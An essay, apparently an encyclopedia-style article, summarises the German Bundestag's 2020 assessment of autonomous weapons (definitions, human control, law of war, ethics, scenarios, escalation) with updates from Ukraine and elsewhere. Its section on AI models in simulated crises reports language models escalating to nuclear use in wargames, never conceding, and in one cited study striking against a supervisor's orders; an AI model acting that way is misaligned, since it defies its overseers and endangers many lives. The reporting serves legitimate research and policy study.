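# The German Bundestag's 2020 technology assessment of autonomous weapon systems

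## How the study came about and what it counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces want such weapons mainly because they need no radio link to a base and can react faster than a human operator. Critics doubt that it is permissible to leave decisions about killing to a machine, and many also fear arms races. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had its technology assessment office study these weapons between 2017 and 2020. The resulting report, *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl 2020), examines how armies might use AWS, how the weapons could affect international security, and what Germany could do about them.

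### The commission and the expert studies

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) advises parliament and its committees on scientific and technical change. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run it since 1990. According to the four-page English summary of the study, TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), the Bundestag's Committee for Education, Research and Technology Assessment decides TAB's work programme, and a standing group with a member from each parliamentary party follows the projects.

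That committee decided in 2001 to monitor new technologies and arms control. TAB delivered two reports in the series, on the military use of space (2003) and on unmanned systems (2011), before the committee commissioned the AWS project in 2017. In its foreword to the parliamentary edition, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), the committee points out that the 2011 report came close to the subject but did not focus specifically on autonomous combat.

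In its call for bids, *Autonome Waffensysteme*, TAB asked for up to three expert studies by 30 October 2017 and required the experts to agree on a working definition at the start. Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud wrote the study on technology, which TAB used mainly for the inventory of existing and planned weapons. Christian Alwardt, Lina-Marieke Hilgert, Götz Neuneck and Johanna Polle, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg, covered security and arms control. Their study is an essential basis for the inventory and for the chapters on scenarios of military use, security and arms-control options. Bernhard Koch and Bernhard Rinke, of the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, wrote the study on ethics, which the ethics chapter follows closely. The chapter on the law of war had no expert study of its own.

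The assessment draws on expert studies from 2017, and Grünwald and Kehl say they finished the text around the end of 2018, almost two years before it was published. They added later events, such as a round of UN talks in March 2019, in footnotes and boxes. The committee signed its foreword on 29 September 2020, TAB published the study in October as its working report no. 187, and the Bundestag issued it on 21 October as paper 19/23672.

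### A loose definition, on purpose

In the study, Grünwald and Kehl describe an AWS as a weapon that carries out tasks on its own, with weak or no outside human control, and that can respond purposefully to unforeseeable events in a complex, changing environment. They decline to give a stricter definition, arguing that a plausible account of the relevant features is enough for analysing strategy, security and ethics.

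The assessment is also skeptical of attempts to define autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Negotiators tend to assume that a treaty would regulate or ban whatever the definition covers, so states define AWS according to their interests. Some disputes over wording are really about deeper disagreements, and some delegations use such disputes to delay the talks.

The definitions they review also have defects. One based on technical features would fit the usual practice of arms control, but technical progress could soon make it obsolete. One based on how much control a human keeps would be closer to what matters legally, but inspectors would have to test the human along with the machine. A third approach is based on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The US Department of Defense took roughly this approach in 2012, when it defined an AWS as a weapon that, once activated,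 can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It classed a weapon that engages only targets a human has selected as semi-autonomous. Grünwald and Kehl find this distinction unconvincing because the two kinds of weapon can technically do the same things, and because the Department left open what "selecting" means and who the operator is. The programmer who picks the images for training the target recognition might count as the operator.

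Two weapons show why the choice of definition matters. Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, patrols a set area, searches for radar signals that match stored signatures, locates the source and dives into it with its warhead. It clearly meets the functional definition of an AWS, but many specialists call it automated because it has little computing power and follows a fairly rigid program. MANTIS, a German close-range air defence system, detects small, fast objects by radar, classifies them and shoots them down with automatic cannon, in principle without human help once someone has switched it on. Most people would call it defensive, but the same hardware could be used to attack under other operating conditions, so a technical definition could not permit defensive use while forbidding offensive use.

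TAB found that AWS in the strict sense did not yet exist. It classed systems like these as precursors because they do not respond purposefully to unforeseen situations. This finding depends on the definition used, since under the functional test AWS had already existed for two decades. Grünwald and Kehl also warned that their account might quickly become outdated and advised parliament to keep monitoring the field.

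### From "in the loop" to meaningful human control

States discuss these questions mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Autonomous weapons, usually called "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) there, have been on its agenda since 2014. Decisions need the consent of every member state. TAB counted 125 in 2020. There are now 128 (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and they have still not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

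Much of the debate is about how much control a human must keep. The popular answer is that there should always be a "human in the loop", the loop being the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the usual scheme a human in the loop gives the order to attack, a human on the loop watches and can override, and a human out of the loop has little or no part. The roboticist Noel Sharkey refined this by separating the choice of target from the decision to attack. Grünwald and Kehl match Sharkey's five levels to the three labels as follows:

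| Level | Who selects the target | Who decides to attack | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | In the loop |
| 2 | Weapon proposes, human chooses | Human | In the loop |
| 3 | Weapon | Weapon, but a human must approve | On the loop |
| 4 | Weapon | Weapon, but a human can override | On the loop |
| 5 | Weapon | Weapon | Out of the loop |

The labels already fit poorly at the third level, where nothing happens without a human's approval. Many people would take that to be exactly what "in the loop" means. A larger problem is that a military operation contains many nested loops. People set war aims, rank them, plan missions, draw up target lists and choose munitions, mostly with the help of complex technical systems. Demanding a human in the loop doesn't specify which of these loops is meant. The authors therefore conclude that the formula cannot define a minimum of human control.

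Many non-governmental organisations and a number of states prefer "meaningful human control", which allows an attack only under three conditions:

- A human operator has adequate information about the aim, effects and context of the attack when planning and assessing it.
- A human starts the attack by a deliberate act.
- The people responsible for planning and carrying out the attack can be held to account for the consequences.

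Meaningful human control requires more than pressing a button, since an operator who does so without understanding the target fails the first condition. The United States rejected the concept in favour of "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement can sometimes bring more precision and speed. In *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging states to preserve meaningful human control.

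### Three tests in the law of war

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, whatever weapons are used. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must examine whether every new weapon is legal before they introduce it. In Germany, a legal unit of the defence ministry does this and keeps the results secret. For an AWS, the examiners would have to show that it complies with the law in every situation its makers intend it for. They could do so only if the weapon behaved very predictably, and nobody had worked out how to test for that. Grünwald and Kehl then discuss each of the law's three core principles.

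The principle of distinction allows attackers to strike only combatants and military objects, and requires them to spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the best-known defender of autonomous weapon systems, holds that machines could do this better than people. Grünwald and Kehl accept that nobody can expect perfection, but they doubt that outperforming people is the right standard. Image recognition sometimes fails in ways no human would, such as misreading a picture after one pixel changes. The standard can also be too low. In dense fog, a machine that only occasionally identified a target correctly might still do better than a soldier who could see nothing, but that would hardly make the attack lawful.

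The assessment's main objection is that identifying an object is different from judging whether it is a legitimate target. Software may well recognise a warship, but an experienced sailor might notice from the hull's angle to the wind and current, and from smoke leaving the engine room, that the ship is in distress and out of the fight. It is also hard to picture how a wounded soldier would surrender to an autonomous weapon system (AWS). The assessment concludes that there is reason to doubt whether AWS will satisfy the principle of distinction in the foreseeable future. It reports Sharkey's stronger claim, that no machine ever will, without adopting it.

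**Proportionality.** An attack may harm civilians, but not excessively in relation to its concrete and direct military advantage. A commander must therefore weigh things that have no common measure, and their weights shift as a war goes on. Destroying the enemy's command network may be decisive in the first week but disastrous when both sides are moving towards negotiations. Sharkey distinguishes an "easy" from a "hard" proportionality problem. The easy one is to choose the munition and aim that do the least collateral damage, and US forces already had software for this, called Bugsplat. The hard one requires qualitative and subjective judgement. The assessment observes that Arkin never quite answers whether software could solve it. It considers the necessary knowledge of the world and understanding of human behaviour to be beyond AWS for the foreseeable future.

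Both verdicts rest partly on what AI could do in 2018. Elsewhere in the study, Grünwald and Kehl list following a conversation between people as something machines cannot do, but machines now do it routinely. This somewhat weakens the argument from missing knowledge, but not the argument that nobody can calculate a tank's worth in civilian lives, which never depended on the state of computing.

**Precaution.** Attackers must choose the available means that harms civilians least and must warn them where circumstances permit. This resembles the easy proportionality problem, and Grünwald and Kehl think AWS could meet this principle more readily than the other two. But they say this helps little. Circumstances can change at any moment between planning and firing, so someone has to judge all three principles together immediately before the attack.

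One proposed solution is "boxed autonomy", in which a commander makes the legal assessment in advance for a limited area and period, and the weapon then acts freely inside that box. MANTIS in automatic mode is an example. Its box has a radius of about 20 kilometres, and the operator opens and closes it with a switch. The approach might also suit the high seas, deep water, no-fly zones and outer space. But civilians can wander into the box, or the target may try to surrender. Worse, the incentive to replace soldiers with machines is strongest in confused, crowded fighting, where nobody can define a reliable box.

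### Dignity, responsibility and TAB's own verdict

Most of the ethics chapter reports how others have answered the question of whether it would be wrong to let a weapon kill people even if it followed every rule.

The argument from human dignity goes back to Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Killing does not always violate this principle, since law and ethics allow killing in self-defence and, within limits, in war. The issue is whether it makes a difference that a machine does the killing. In a 2006 ruling that serves as a guide, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, even if the passengers will almost certainly die anyway, because doing so would turn them into objects. Grünwald and Kehl, following Koch and Rinke, conclude from such considerations that whoever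 kills a human being should at least recognise the victim as one. An AWS can classify a shape as "human", but it does not understand what that means.

The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply that long-range weapons involve no such recognition either, so accepting the argument would mean condemning almost every modern arsenal. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher would judge a weapon by its effects on the people under it, such as the trauma of constant threat, rather than by whether it is autonomous. Grünwald and Kehl themselves find it plausible to call such killing degrading, but add that the argument has narrow limits because it convinces only those who share its starting intuitions.

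The second argument concerns the "responsibility gap": the more autonomously a weapon operates, the harder it becomes to hold a person responsible for what it does. Grünwald and Kehl argue that the state remains legally responsible, since launching the weapon is an act of its armed forces, though they concede that this reading is still disputed internationally. Individuals are harder to hold liable. A commander is criminally liable only for knowing of a coming war crime or negligently accepting it, and either is difficult to prove when the weapon behaves unpredictably. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to show that a defect in a complex and secret machine caused the violation. Grünwald and Kehl conclude that a legal gap is opening and that lawmakers could narrow it. Strict liability, which already applies to keepers of animals in Germany, would make those who deploy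 the weapon liable without proof of fault, and onboard recorders would help to reconstruct what happened.

No statute can assign moral guilt in this way. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if nobody has a killing on their conscience, the death becomes like a natural disaster or an accident, and that this shows contempt for the life lost. Vincent Müller, also a philosopher, denies that such a gap in moral responsibility rules out AWS. Grünwald and Kehl judge that the moral argument relies on much the same intuitions as the argument from dignity and establishes no more.

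TAB gives its own position in a single paragraph, marked as such, near the end of the chapter. In its view, two considerations weigh most against using AWS, and the responsibility gap is not one of them. The first is incalculable risk, from malfunctions with dramatic consequences to arms races and a greater danger of war. The second is constitutional, since Germany has bound itself to respect and protect human dignity without reservation. TAB argues that even if the dignity argument is doubtful, the mere possibility of a violation should be reason enough for the federal government to refrain from developing and using AWS and to work for an international ban.

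This is a clever way to get a firm recommendation out of an unproven argument, but it works only for a state with such a constitution. It is also easy to miss, because in the summary at the front of the study Grünwald and Kehl write only that doubts about the legitimacy of AWS clearly predominate, and they list a German renunciation as one option among several. They also heavily qualify the verdict itself, writing that most of the ethical objections would disappear if engineers could build AWS that left humans in adequate control of the use of force, including the choice of targets.

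## The five scenarios of military use

In their fifth chapter, Grünwald and Kehl ask where armed forces would gain most from AWS. They infer from research programmes what future systems could do, then identify missions that suit these capabilities. They use these missions to build five scenarios: long missions at sea, attacks in defended areas, special operations, combat between autonomous weapons, and nuclear-armed systems. They assign no probabilities or dates to the scenarios. They call the technical properties and availability of future AWS speculative, and warn that such forecasts tend to project current thinking onto future technology.

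Grünwald and Kehl draw mostly on American sources for the chapter, relying heavily on planning papers from the US armed forces and on Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Robotics on the Battlefield* (2014), Scharre argued that the main advantages of individual uninhabited systems were range, persistence and daring. Military planning papers serve partly to justify buying the technology, but Grünwald and Kehl report an objection to almost every advantage they list.

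Grünwald and Kehl also sorted missions by what autonomy would contribute. Speed matters most in air defence and cyber defence, and endurance in long reconnaissance flights. Systems that can operate without GPS or radio contact would suit strikes on well-defended territory and the hunt for submarines and mines. They expected largely autonomous systems to appear first in the air, at sea, in space and in deserts, where there are few obstacles. Cities and the insides of buildings are much harder for robots to move through.

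### Endurance, cost and numbers

One example, which comes from Scharre, shows how much endurance can matter. An air force based in Sicily wants at least one reconnaissance aircraft over a target area around the clock. Its unmanned aircraft can stay up for 24 hours and its manned aircraft for 8. The time left over the target depends on the journey there and back:

| Target area | Flight time each way | Unmanned: hours on watch | Unmanned: aircraft needed | Manned: hours on watch | Manned: aircraft needed |
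|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 2 hours | 20 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Mali | 8 hours | 8 | 4 | None | Out of reach |

A manned aircraft would use up its entire flying time getting to Mali. Removing the pilot allows longer flights, but a remotely controlled drone has the same endurance as an autonomous one, so the example does little to show whether software should choose targets.

The argument that unmanned systems save money is weaker. An hour's flight by the Global Hawk, an unmanned American reconnaissance aircraft, cost about $49,000, against about $31,000 for the manned U-2 spy plane. The British defence ministry concluded that unmanned aircraft can cost as much to run as manned ones, or more, because they need ground stations, data networks and logistical support. However, a fighter pilot must fly 10 to 20 hours a month to stay in practice, while drone operators can do most of their training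 in simulators. One operator might also supervise several autonomous aircraft at once. Grünwald and Kehl leave the question open, partly because manned and unmanned systems often do different jobs. The Sea Hunter, an unmanned American ship, for example, costs $15,000 to $20,000 a day to run and a destroyer about $700,000, but the destroyer displaces nearly 70 times as much water.

When machines take over dull work, people who only wait for a system to report something unusual become less vigilant. Grünwald and Kehl cite a finding that such lapses triggered more than half of the accidents involving crew members on the US Air Force's Predator drone missions.

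According to the assessment, swarms open up entirely new uses. A swarm is a large group of unmanned systems that coordinate towards a common goal, much as flocks of birds do. Each member needs only simple rules and a little communication with the others. An opponent then faces many targets at once, which can overload its defences. A swarm also loses fighting power gradually as drones are destroyed, rather than all at once like a single large aircraft. Cheap disposable drones could, for instance, close an airfield by waiting nearby and taking off together at the sound of an approaching plane. The obvious defence against a swarm is another swarm, and Scharre suggested that good tactics and coordination software might then matter more than the quality of the individual drones.

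### Long missions at sea

In the sea scenario, unmanned vessels operate across the oceans for weeks or months. Underwater craft are more promising than surface vessels because they are hard to detect and avoid surface weather. They could shadow suspicious ships, support frigates and carrier groups on request, or find, identify and torpedo enemy submarines and warships on their own.

Autonomy matters more underwater than anywhere else because seawater absorbs radio waves, so nobody can steer a deep-running craft remotely over long distances. There are also few civilians on the open sea. But poor radio contact makes it very hard to supervise the craft, call off an attack or coordinate a swarm. If a submerged craft attacked a warship without recognising that it was in distress and out of the fight, its commanders might learn of the mistake only afterwards. Grünwald and Kehl also expect opponents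 to respond by laying networks of underwater sensors.

At the time of the 2020 assessment, navies used underwater drones mostly for reconnaissance and mine clearance, and the development of armed ones had barely begun. In September 2025 the Australian government ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks, extra-large autonomous submarines that it intends to use for both surveillance and strikes. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service announced that its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage. That attack was much simpler than the open-ocean hunt in the scenario, because the submarine was moored and planners could know its position in advance.

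### Attacks in defended areas

Armed drones became famous in places such as Afghanistan, where the side using them controlled the sky. In a defended area, an opponent uses air defences, missiles and jamming to keep others out. The drones of 2020 would have fared badly there because they had little stealth, could not outmanoeuvre an attacker, and depended on a data link that an opponent could detect or disrupt. Grünwald and Kehl note that an opponent could bring one down by flying alongside it in a helicopter and shooting at it.

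The assessment's main illustration, again from Scharre, is an aircraft carrier facing a coast defended by the DF-21D, a Chinese anti-ship missile with a range of 810 nautical miles. The manned jets in the comparison have combat radii of 500 to 650 nautical miles, so the carrier would have to enter the missile's range before they could reach a target on land. A proposed unmanned jet with a radius of 1,500 nautical miles could attack while the carrier stayed well outside that range. As with the flights from Sicily, the extra distance comes from leaving out the pilot. Autonomy would help once the jet was over hostile territory, since an aircraft that sends and receives nothing is harder to find and has no control link to jam. Swarms could also distract or overwhelm the air defences. The defender would probably respond with a longer-range missile, which would force the carrier farther from the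 coast.

The war in Ukraine has tested the argument about jamming, though with much cheaper machines. Both armies rely on small "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Radio interference can cut the link and send the drone off course. According to Trench Art, an online publication that covers the war, the widespread adoption of AI for terminal guidance has largely solved this problem for Ukrainian units. The software takes over for the last part of the flight, so the drone can still hit its target after the pilot has lost contact. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one such system, and dozens of Ukrainian units already use its autonomous drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. The company's head told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective",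 but this figure deserves some scepticism because he sells the drones.

Russia has gone further in removing the pilot. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and some designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She does not say whether the drones that hit Kyiv were among these.

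These cases differ widely in how much control they leave to a person. In 2020 TAB could still write that a human commander or operator selected the target, decided to attack and released the weapon. That remains roughly true of terminal guidance if the pilot picks the target and the software only completes the approach. But the software may also find the target. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, in *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), quote someone praising a Ukrainian system because its AI picks out a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square, when the pilot may not see the target at all. A pilot who approves that square is still in the loop in Sharkey's scheme, but may lack the information that meaningful human control requires. The V2U, if Frontliner describes it correctly, belongs at the out-of-the-loop end of Sharkey's scale.

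### Special operations

Grünwald and Kehl are more cautious about special operations, such as raids on the leaders of a terrorist group. These missions take long preparation and matter greatly to the governments that order them, so relying on AWS alone would probably be too risky. Soldiers would instead carry small robots, some perhaps no bigger than insects, and send them ahead to scout or secure the surroundings. In a city, the robots could report where enemy fighters were and which rooms were occupied. They could also kill selected individuals.

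The soldier stays close by and directs the robots, so humans keep more control than in the other scenarios. The drawbacks are mostly practical. Very small machines may not cope with strong wind or rain, and cluttered ground is hard to navigate. Covert use also raises a political problem, because a government that sends unmarked robots built from shop-bought parts can deny responsibility, and the country under attack will struggle to justify a response.

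No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 matches the insect-sized scout, but ground robots working alongside soldiers have advanced. TAB had found that they lagged well behind aircraft. Most of those in service were unarmed, and Russia's armed Uran-9 had apparently disappointed in Syria. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 429th Achilles brigade and the company TENCORE tested an AI navigation system for ground robots during a combat mission in December 2026, and calls this the world's first AI-controlled mission by an unmanned ground vehicle. The test concerned route-finding, not target selection, and took place in regular fighting rather than a special operation.

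Ground robots are already changing regular fighting, too. In *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, Tucker (2026) reports that in the spring and summer of 2026 Ukrainian forces combined air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to retake territory while risking fewer soldiers. Grünwald and Kehl mentioned that ground robots might help infantry break through enemy lines, but did not make this one of their five scenarios.

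### Autonomous weapons against each other

A state that expects to face AWS will want some of its own. Grünwald and Kehl therefore consider combat between autonomous systems likely when opponents have similar technology. They mainly mean air combat. A human pilot can withstand about nine times the acceleration of gravity, which limits how sharply a manned jet can turn, and AI had already beaten human pilots in simulated dogfights. Strategists were not yet paying much attention to ground combat between robots.

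Grünwald and Kehl warn that fighting between autonomous weapons could still harm people. Unless it takes place in an isolated part of the battlefield, its speed and firepower would endanger anyone nearby, and the pace might leave operators no chance to step in. Nobody can predict how the two sides' software would interact, or test this beforehand, because neither side will give the other access to its weapons. Grünwald and Kehl also fear that such exchanges could start or escalate a conflict.

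Drones now routinely fight other drones, but mostly in simpler ways than the dogfights in the scenario. Ukraine builds cheap interceptors solely to destroy other drones in the air. "We opened the chapter of the war of drones with drones," a spokesman for the manufacturer General Cherry says in Arab News' *From AI to Starlink*. Interceptors need not be autonomous, so they do not by themselves show that software is making the decisions on both sides.

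Tests with larger aircraft come closer to what Grünwald and Kehl imagined. In December 2025 Boeing announced that its unmanned MQ-28 Ghost Bat had destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile in Australia. The Ghost Bat flew with a manned fighter and a command aircraft, and the command aircraft's crew authorised the shot. The target did not fight back, so the test does not show how two autonomous opponents would behave.

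### Nuclear-armed systems

The last scenario is the most speculative, although strategists were already discussing it. Missiles and hypersonic vehicles with nuclear warheads might steer themselves on the final approach, and autonomous aircraft might carry nuclear weapons around enemy radar. The most developed version is again underwater, where uncrewed, reactor-powered craft would hide in the deep sea for months until a radio command activated them. Their ability to strike back from a safe distance after a nuclear attack on their home country would serve as a deterrent.

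People would have to give the command in this version, so the decision to go to war stays with them. The signal would also have to reach a craft deep under water, the same difficulty that makes control hard in the sea scenario. Other versions would speed up retaliation, leaving less time to check whether an attack was real. Grünwald and Kehl cite accidents, malfunctions and enemy countermeasures as arguments against the idea, and add that the world already has plenty of nuclear weapons.

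The Bundestag report cites the American assessment that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, then known as Status-6, but reliable information about its technology and progress was not available at the time. Russia now calls it Poseidon. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced a test in which a submarine launched the weapon and it ran on its own reactor for the first time. If that is accurate, the propulsion works, but the announcement did not establish how autonomous the weapon is or whether it is ready for service.

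### Countermeasures and the cheap drone

Grünwald and Kehl noted that hardly anyone had studied how an opponent might defend against AWS. They named jamming, false GPS signals and hacking as possible defenses, and suggested that some low-tech methods could be very effective, such as nets to catch small drones, inflatable dummies, and heat sources to mislead heat-seeking sensors.

The guess about nets has proved to be a good one. Arab News describes protective nets along roads near the Ukrainian front, anti-drone cages on trucks, and machine guns as a last resort. Electronic defences are likely to become less effective, since a drone that guides itself doesn't need the link that a jammer attacks. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("It is no longer possible to stop the development"), Maksym Savanevskyi discusses why electronic warfare may be losing its effect against AI guidance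 and what dummy targets can achieve. The software has to recognise its target, so it may misidentify a convincing dummy as real.

None of the five scenarios quite describes the weapon that has since done most to bring autonomy into combat, a cheap, mass-produced drone that finds its own way to the target. Scharre had argued in *Report Preview* (2014) that rising prices were shrinking the number of weapons armies could afford, and that low-cost unmanned systems could let them field large numbers again. Grünwald and Kehl took up this idea in their passage on swarms, but their scenarios focus on carrier jets, ocean-going submarines and tiny scouts for elite soldiers.

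The Russian systems that Kryzhanivska describes use widely available parts, including a single-board computer that costs about $100. Such drones can be useful without coordinating as a swarm. Cities have also been less of an obstacle than the chapter suggests, because a drone attacking from above does not have to navigate streets and buildings. Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin estimates that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He believes Russia is using the city to calibrate the drones' AI guidance, with civilians' videos showing where they hit.

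A weapon's price also affects who decides how much to delegate to its software. A navy ordering an autonomous submarine has years to settle what the submarine may attack and when a person must approve, while a unit whose inexpensive drones keep losing their signal has a reason on every routine sortie to let the software complete the mission.

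## Escalation, arms races and proliferation

Grünwald and Kehl discuss international security in their sixth chapter. They knew of no AWS in the strict sense, so they reason from the properties such weapons would have and from experience with remotely controlled drones. They group the dangers into three categories: arms races and uncontrolled spread, a lower threshold for using force, and first strikes that leave the victim unable to retaliate.

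### Would governments go to war more readily?

According to one argument, AWS make war more likely because elected governments have to justify themselves when their troops die, and they face less of that pressure if machines take the risks. Physical and psychological distance from the fighting may weaken inhibitions further. The public might then come to accept war as a normal matter of diplomatic and economic calculation rather than a last resort. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) extends the argument to wars between major powers. It adds that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian authorities would have more difficulty seeing what was happening, which would help armies hide war crimes.

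Grünwald and Kehl reply that anything that protects a country's own soldiers lowers the threshold for using force, and that armed drones already do so, so AWS would only strengthen an existing trend. They add that faster use of force could also prevent suffering, for instance where warlords terrorise a population. Their main reply is that the argument is much weaker for roughly equal opponents, because the attacker must expect painful retaliation or even full-scale war, and that nuclear powers have the most reason to hold back.

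Jürgen Altmann, who co-wrote TAB's technology study, argued in his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019) to a Bundestag subcommittee that armies want AWS for fighting equally strong opponents. Against much weaker ones, he said, their remotely controlled drones are already safe, so they have no military need for autonomous attack. If so, the threshold argument is strongest for wars against weaker opponents, where autonomy adds least. But weaker opponents could also use jammers, as both armies in Ukraine do, and autonomy might then make low-risk strikes possible again.

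Soldiers have sometimes refused to act against their own people, but a ruler with AWS would not need their consent. This version of the argument does not depend on retaliation. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, suggested in 2015 that authoritarian regimes might prefer fully automated systems because they distrust human security forces. Grünwald and Kehl do not rule out domestic use in democracies either. In 2015 North Dakota allowed its police to fly drones armed with tear gas, rubber bullets and pepper spray.

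### How a crisis could run out of control

AWS might also calm a crisis. They could gather and analyse more information in less time, which would give leaders longer to think. Defensive systems might discourage an attack, and so might a credible threat of massive automatic retaliation. Grünwald and Kehl set against this the danger that Scharre calls a "flash war". Altmann described how one might start:

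1. During a crisis, two fleets of autonomous weapons move close to each other, and each watches for signs of attack. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds, so both sides have programmed their weapons to react at once rather than risk losing them.
2. A sensor on one side misreads something harmless, such as a glint of sunlight that resembles the exhaust of a missile being launched. A sudden movement or a simple software error could have the same effect.
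3. The software "returns" fire, although nobody has attacked.
4. The other fleet detects a real attack and replies. The two sides are now fighting, though neither government wanted to and nobody had time to check the first signal.

Human supervision would be of limited help. It needs a permanent radio link, and a supervisor who held fire in a doubtful case would lose the fleet if the attack was real. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm. He had some time to think because missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between continents, whereas someone overseeing the two fleets would have only seconds.

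The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crashes" of financial markets. In 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). A flash war would have the same causes: rivals write their programs separately and cannot test them against each other beforehand, and the programs act faster than people can follow. But the stock market recovered, whereas nobody can undo a deadly attack. Altmann also points out that stock markets introduced an emergency stop after the first crashes, which supervisors can use when prices swing too sharply, while no authority above states could halt a battle in this way.

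The analogy also fails for a more reassuring reason. A crash can happen entirely within the trading computers, but a war continues only if governments keep fighting after the first exchange, and they may decide not to, especially if only machines have been lost. Grünwald and Kehl worry about a state sending an unmanned aircraft into foreign territory to gather intelligence. Because no pilot is at risk, the state is more tempted to send the aircraft, and the other state may be more willing to shoot it down. They see this as a new source of escalation that could arise in smouldering border disputes, such as the one between India and China. However, the absence of a pilot can also make it easier to stop. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

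The speed of autonomous weapons could cause a war even without a false alarm. If the side that fires first can destroy the other's weapons before they are used, each side may strike pre-emptively because it expects the other to do the same.

Automatic retaliation has a similar double effect. The Soviet Union came close to it with its Dead Hand system. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a bunker, who made the final decision.

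Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. They randomly varied the wording of the threat. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. All three surveys also gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than explicit threats that left the launch to people. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought automation made accidental use more likely. Automation makes the threat more credible by removing a person who might refuse to launch, but that person might also have recognised a false alarm.

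### AI models in simulated crises

Grünwald and Kehl had no experiments to draw on about how AI behaves in a crisis. Researchers have since run many, mostly with large language models playing national leaders or their advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so these experiments are more relevant to the advice leaders might receive from AI. They do not test the software of a weapon that has seconds to react.

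In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose move it had changed. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent had no direct way to tell them from deliberate attacks.

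Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a move that was already extreme. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This fits the worry about haste, although a deadline several turns away is different from having seven seconds before a missile hits. The deadlines also appeared only in particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves.

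The results look less dramatic when models answer single questions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Most of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and a model that inconsistent would be of little use as an adviser in a crisis, even if its answers were moderate on average.

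Elbaum and Panter (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each setting. Nearly eliminating the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, and no country used nuclear weapons in those runs. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. Their result also depends on users wanting restraint and asking for it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes tests of 12 other models in which nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's orders,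 and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

### The nuclear balance

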